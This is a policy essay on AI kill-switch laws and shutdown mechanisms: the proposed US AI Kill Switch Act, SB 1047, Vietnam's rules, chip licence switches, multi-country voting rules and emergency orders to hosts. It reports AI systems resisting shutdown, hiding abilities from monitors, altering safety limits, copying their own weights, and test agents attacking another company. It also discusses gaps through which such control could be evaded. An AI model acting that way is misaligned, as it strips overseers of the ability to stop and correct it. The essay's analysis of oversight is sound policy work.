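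Suppose a hospital in Hanoi uses a triage assistant that a Vietnamese firm built on an American model, and the assistant misdirects patients. The hospital reports the errors, the Vietnamese firm suspends the assistant, and the state can order the firm to act if it hesitates. The law is less clear about what the American company must do, because it made the model but not the system. Even if the company counts as a developer, Vietnam would have the usual difficulty enforcing an order against a foreign firm.

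Most of these powers apply only after an incident, with one temporary exception. Systems running before the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the state can have a system suspended or terminated if it finds a risk of serious harm.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a system in operation. The details below come from the text Lieu posted, which is dated ten days before he introduced the bill.

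The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop covered AI systems. A system is covered if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system or a product containing one, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions within 90 days and then every year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial offerings are exempt.

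Each covered company would have to be able to stop the model from answering, terminate users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also consider requiring less drastic steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving customers to an earlier version. It would weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

**Who may order a stop, and when.** The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and would act through the department's cybersecurity agency. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the company would carry out the order itself, since officials would get no direct access to its servers. The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing.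 The bill lists four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage;
- it conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by altering its own safety restrictions or getting at its own weights.

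This trigger comes too late and is too easily met. The Secretary would have to wait for an incident, however clear the danger, and a company would have 15 days to report one. In June 2026, the government was worried about what a jailbreak of Fable 5 might make possible, so the Secretary would probably have had no incident to rely on. Yet three of the four kinds of covered incident require no harm. Read literally, the definition includes a bank's assistant that keeps working for half a minute after being told to stop, so that it can finish a spreadsheet. If models resist shutdown in everyday use about as often as in the benign tests Perez cites, a Secretary who wanted a reason to act against a developer could find one in most weeks.

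The main restraint is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so a half-minute failure to follow instructions shouldn't justify a shutdown. The listed actions all restrict or halt the system, and retraining isn't among them. But an order "may include" these actions, which leaves room for the Secretary to demand other changes, such as a new filter.

After an order, the company must preserve the weights and operating records, tell affected customers where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check its compliance. Defying an order can cost $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that barely met the $500 million threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days.

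The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. Perez notes that an order would have no time limit and no stated conditions for switching the system back on. Only the company can use this procedure, so a customer in Legion LegalTech's position would have to find another way to challenge the order in court.

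### Hosts, foreign developers and other people's copies

A firm that only rents out machines or a building isn't covered, because it doesn't offer the model to anyone. A cloud company that sells access to somebody else's model through its own service might be covered, if it earns enough from that model. Amazon itself could then be subject to an order about Claude, depending on whether Amazon or Anthropic "operates" the model on Amazon's cloud. The bill doesn't define "operates".

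The bill doesn't exclude foreign companies, and the department could investigate abroad where other law allows it. American courts presume that federal laws apply only within the United States unless Congress says otherwise, so an order to a Chinese developer would most likely cover only service to American customers. The developer needn't appoint a representative, and the bill gives the Secretary no power to have American internet providers block a developer that refuses to comply.

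Copies of a model are the largest gap, because a covered company only has to be able to stop its own technology. A start-up that hosts Kimi K3 for customers is exempt unless it earns half a billion dollars from doing so. The department must consider how companies release weights when it revises the definitions, so it could cover more hosts. It would still have to find private copies one at a time. The listed incidents include a model obtaining its own weights without permission, but if the model has already copied them to someone else's machine, an order to the developer won't stop that copy.

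The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they attacked another company. The bill's definition of red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment supports that argument. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and the agents were still working on the test.

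As of 26 November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends. If he has to reintroduce it in January, its chances may improve, because House Democrats will be in the majority and have elected him to their fourth-ranking post.

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary could therefore act without waiting for ten deaths. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress passed both bills, a developer could have to answer to one department for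 its running models and to another for its development work.

### California's "full shutdown"

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under their control. Developers would have had to state in advance the conditions under which they would carry out a shutdown, taking into account the risk that it would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

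The shutdown duty was limited to derivatives under the developer's control after open-weight developers objected that they couldn't switch off copies on strangers' computers. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it to make clear that they wouldn't have to. This was fair, since nobody should be liable for failing to do the impossible, but it also meant that a developer could satisfy the duty while thousands of copies kept running.

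Unlike the federal bill, SB 1047 gave no agency the power to order an emergency shutdown. But in some circumstances it would also have required operators of large computing clusters, a kind of host the federal bill leaves out, to have a shutdown capability.

Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection also applies to the federal bill, which uses the same $100 million figure and adds a revenue test. A model can be dangerous without making money, and one run for a criminal purpose may have no reported revenue.

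### Controls that states could operate together

A national law can't bind a host in a country that hasn't adopted it, so some researchers have proposed controls that several states would operate together. The controls that are easiest to build are those for running models. Cloud companies already check who their customers are, keep logs and close accounts. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 such mechanisms rest on technology that major commercial providers already use. Cooperating states could also set up shared certification bodies.

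These controls assume that whoever runs the model cooperates. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. An agreement built on them would help governments restrain companies but do little about a member government that cheated.

Switches inside the processors would be harder to evade. Ansari describes three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Without a fresh licence, the block stops part of the chip working.
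- A separate guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which checks everything going into and out of the AI chip.
- The performance counters that chips like Nvidia's H100 already contain, adapted to enforce a limit.

The first design needs little space. Its ten thousand blocks, with at most 40,000 transistors each, would use no more than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. However, every block is exposed on the chip. The second design is easier to protect but has a single point of failure. The third is cheap but easy to tamper with, because engineers made the counters for debugging.

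Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the firms had started in April 2026, the switches would have become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Older chips would still work without a licence. The plan also requires chip manufacturing to stay concentrated in a few firms and countries, and Ansari thinks the time left to act under those conditions is shrinking.

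He argues for chips that reveal tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because no chip can be completely tamper-proof. A state that broke the mechanism would be caught, but its model would keep running while the other states decided what to do.

Withholding a chip licence also stops everything on the processor, not just one model. Withholding licences from a data centre in Frankfurt would halt every customer's work there, and the dangerous model could keep running on licensed chips elsewhere.

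### Five countries and one switch

Suppose five countries agree to share such a switch. The chips need a new licence every day, and each country holds one of five digital keys. If a licence needs all five signatures, any one country can halt the chips by refusing to sign. If it needs three, the chips stop only when three countries refuse, because two refusals still leave three signatures. In general, if a licence needs *k* signatures out of *n*, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to halt the chips.

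Which rule is better depends on how often countries make mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five countries independently votes to halt a dangerous model with probability 80% and a safe one, through error or rivalry, with probability 10%. Under the any-one rule, the chance of wrongly halting a safe model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the chance of failing to halt a dangerous one is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%.

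| Votes needed to halt | Chance of halting a safe model | Chance of failing to halt a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 0.03% |
| Any two | 8% | 0.7% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 6% |
| All five | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring three votes nearly eliminates wrongful halts but lets about one dangerous model in 17 continue. To choose between the rules, the countries also need to know what share of alarms are real. If 1 alarm in 100 is real, the any-one rule produces about 40 more wrongful halts per 100 alarms than the three-vote rule and prevents 0.058 failed stops. The any-one rule is better only if a failed stop is more than about 700 times as bad as a wrongful halt. Someone who expects a failed stop to kill millions of people might accept that trade-off, but a hospital that lost its systems 40 times would probably leave the scheme.

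But if three of the five countries are allies that always vote together, the three-vote rule lets them alone decide whether to halt the model. The chance of a wrongful halt rises from 0.9% to 10%, and the chance of a failed stop from 6% to 20%, because the decision now depends on the allies' shared judgment. The other two countries would have little reason to join. The country whose company owns the model will also be reluctant to vote for a halt, and a rival country may be quick to do so.

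A compromise would let any one country halt the chips for, say, three days and require three votes to extend the halt. Most wrongful halts would then be short. A country could still cause trouble by halting the chips repeatedly, so it would need to lose this right for a while after a halt the others refused to extend.

### Emergency orders to hosts

Governments could act much sooner against hosts. Perez proposes a law that would let the agency overseeing an AI system order compute providers, model-hosting services, and operators of the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt specified activity when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. His proposal also includes a plan, made before deployment, that would bind every party whose help might be needed for a halt.

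The argument for this power is strong because a host is often the only company a government can reach, like the Dublin subsidiary that Article 93 doesn't cover. A host can also cut off an account before anyone knows who controls it, which would have helped when Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents were attacking it.

A government could abuse the power by using it against a critic's website or a foreign competitor and calling it an emergency. A host is also a poor defender of its customer's rights, because it may lose much more by refusing an order than the one account it loses by obeying. Perez would require each order to name the activity, give reasons, state the conditions for resuming service, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Affected parties could get prompt review, which has to be open to the developer and its customers because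 the host may not object. The June order against Anthropic gave no reasons and had no expiry date, so these rules would improve on the US government's existing powers under export law, though they wouldn't restrain a government that ignores its own courts.

Criminals could abuse the power too, by forging orders. In 2021, hackers got customer data from Apple and Meta by posing as police making emergency requests. Perez would therefore require hosts to verify who issued an order and whether that official had the authority to issue it, using methods the AI agent can't influence. These checks would delay emergency orders, which are meant to work quickly.

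TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises another concern about the federal bill, that a shutdown could interrupt services people depend on. This concern is more serious for hosts, because a host may be unable to separate one dangerous agent from the rest of a customer's work. If the customer is a hospital network, the host may have to cut off everything or nothing. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water running. He finds no such duty in existing continuity rules or AI laws. Meeting it would be expensive, since staff would have to keep practising work that a machine normally does. But these organisations need some fallback anyway, because a model can disappear without any order to a host, as Fable 5 did.

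Perez would also delay some of an agent's actions, for example by holding a large transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. Officials could then take an hour to write a narrow order instead of immediately cutting off the customer entirely.

The last objection is that hosts and their customers would move abroad. There seems to be little evidence either way. A gigawatt data centre can't move, and a large cloud company wouldn't give up the American or European market to avoid a power that governments would rarely use. A small country is at greater risk, because a developer choosing between two sites might prefer the one that no official can shut down. States could reduce this risk by adopting the same rules together, or by applying them to any cloud company that sells to their residents, wherever its servers are. As with private copies of R1, the few customers who most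 need stopping could still avoid the rules by renting machines in a country that has neither.
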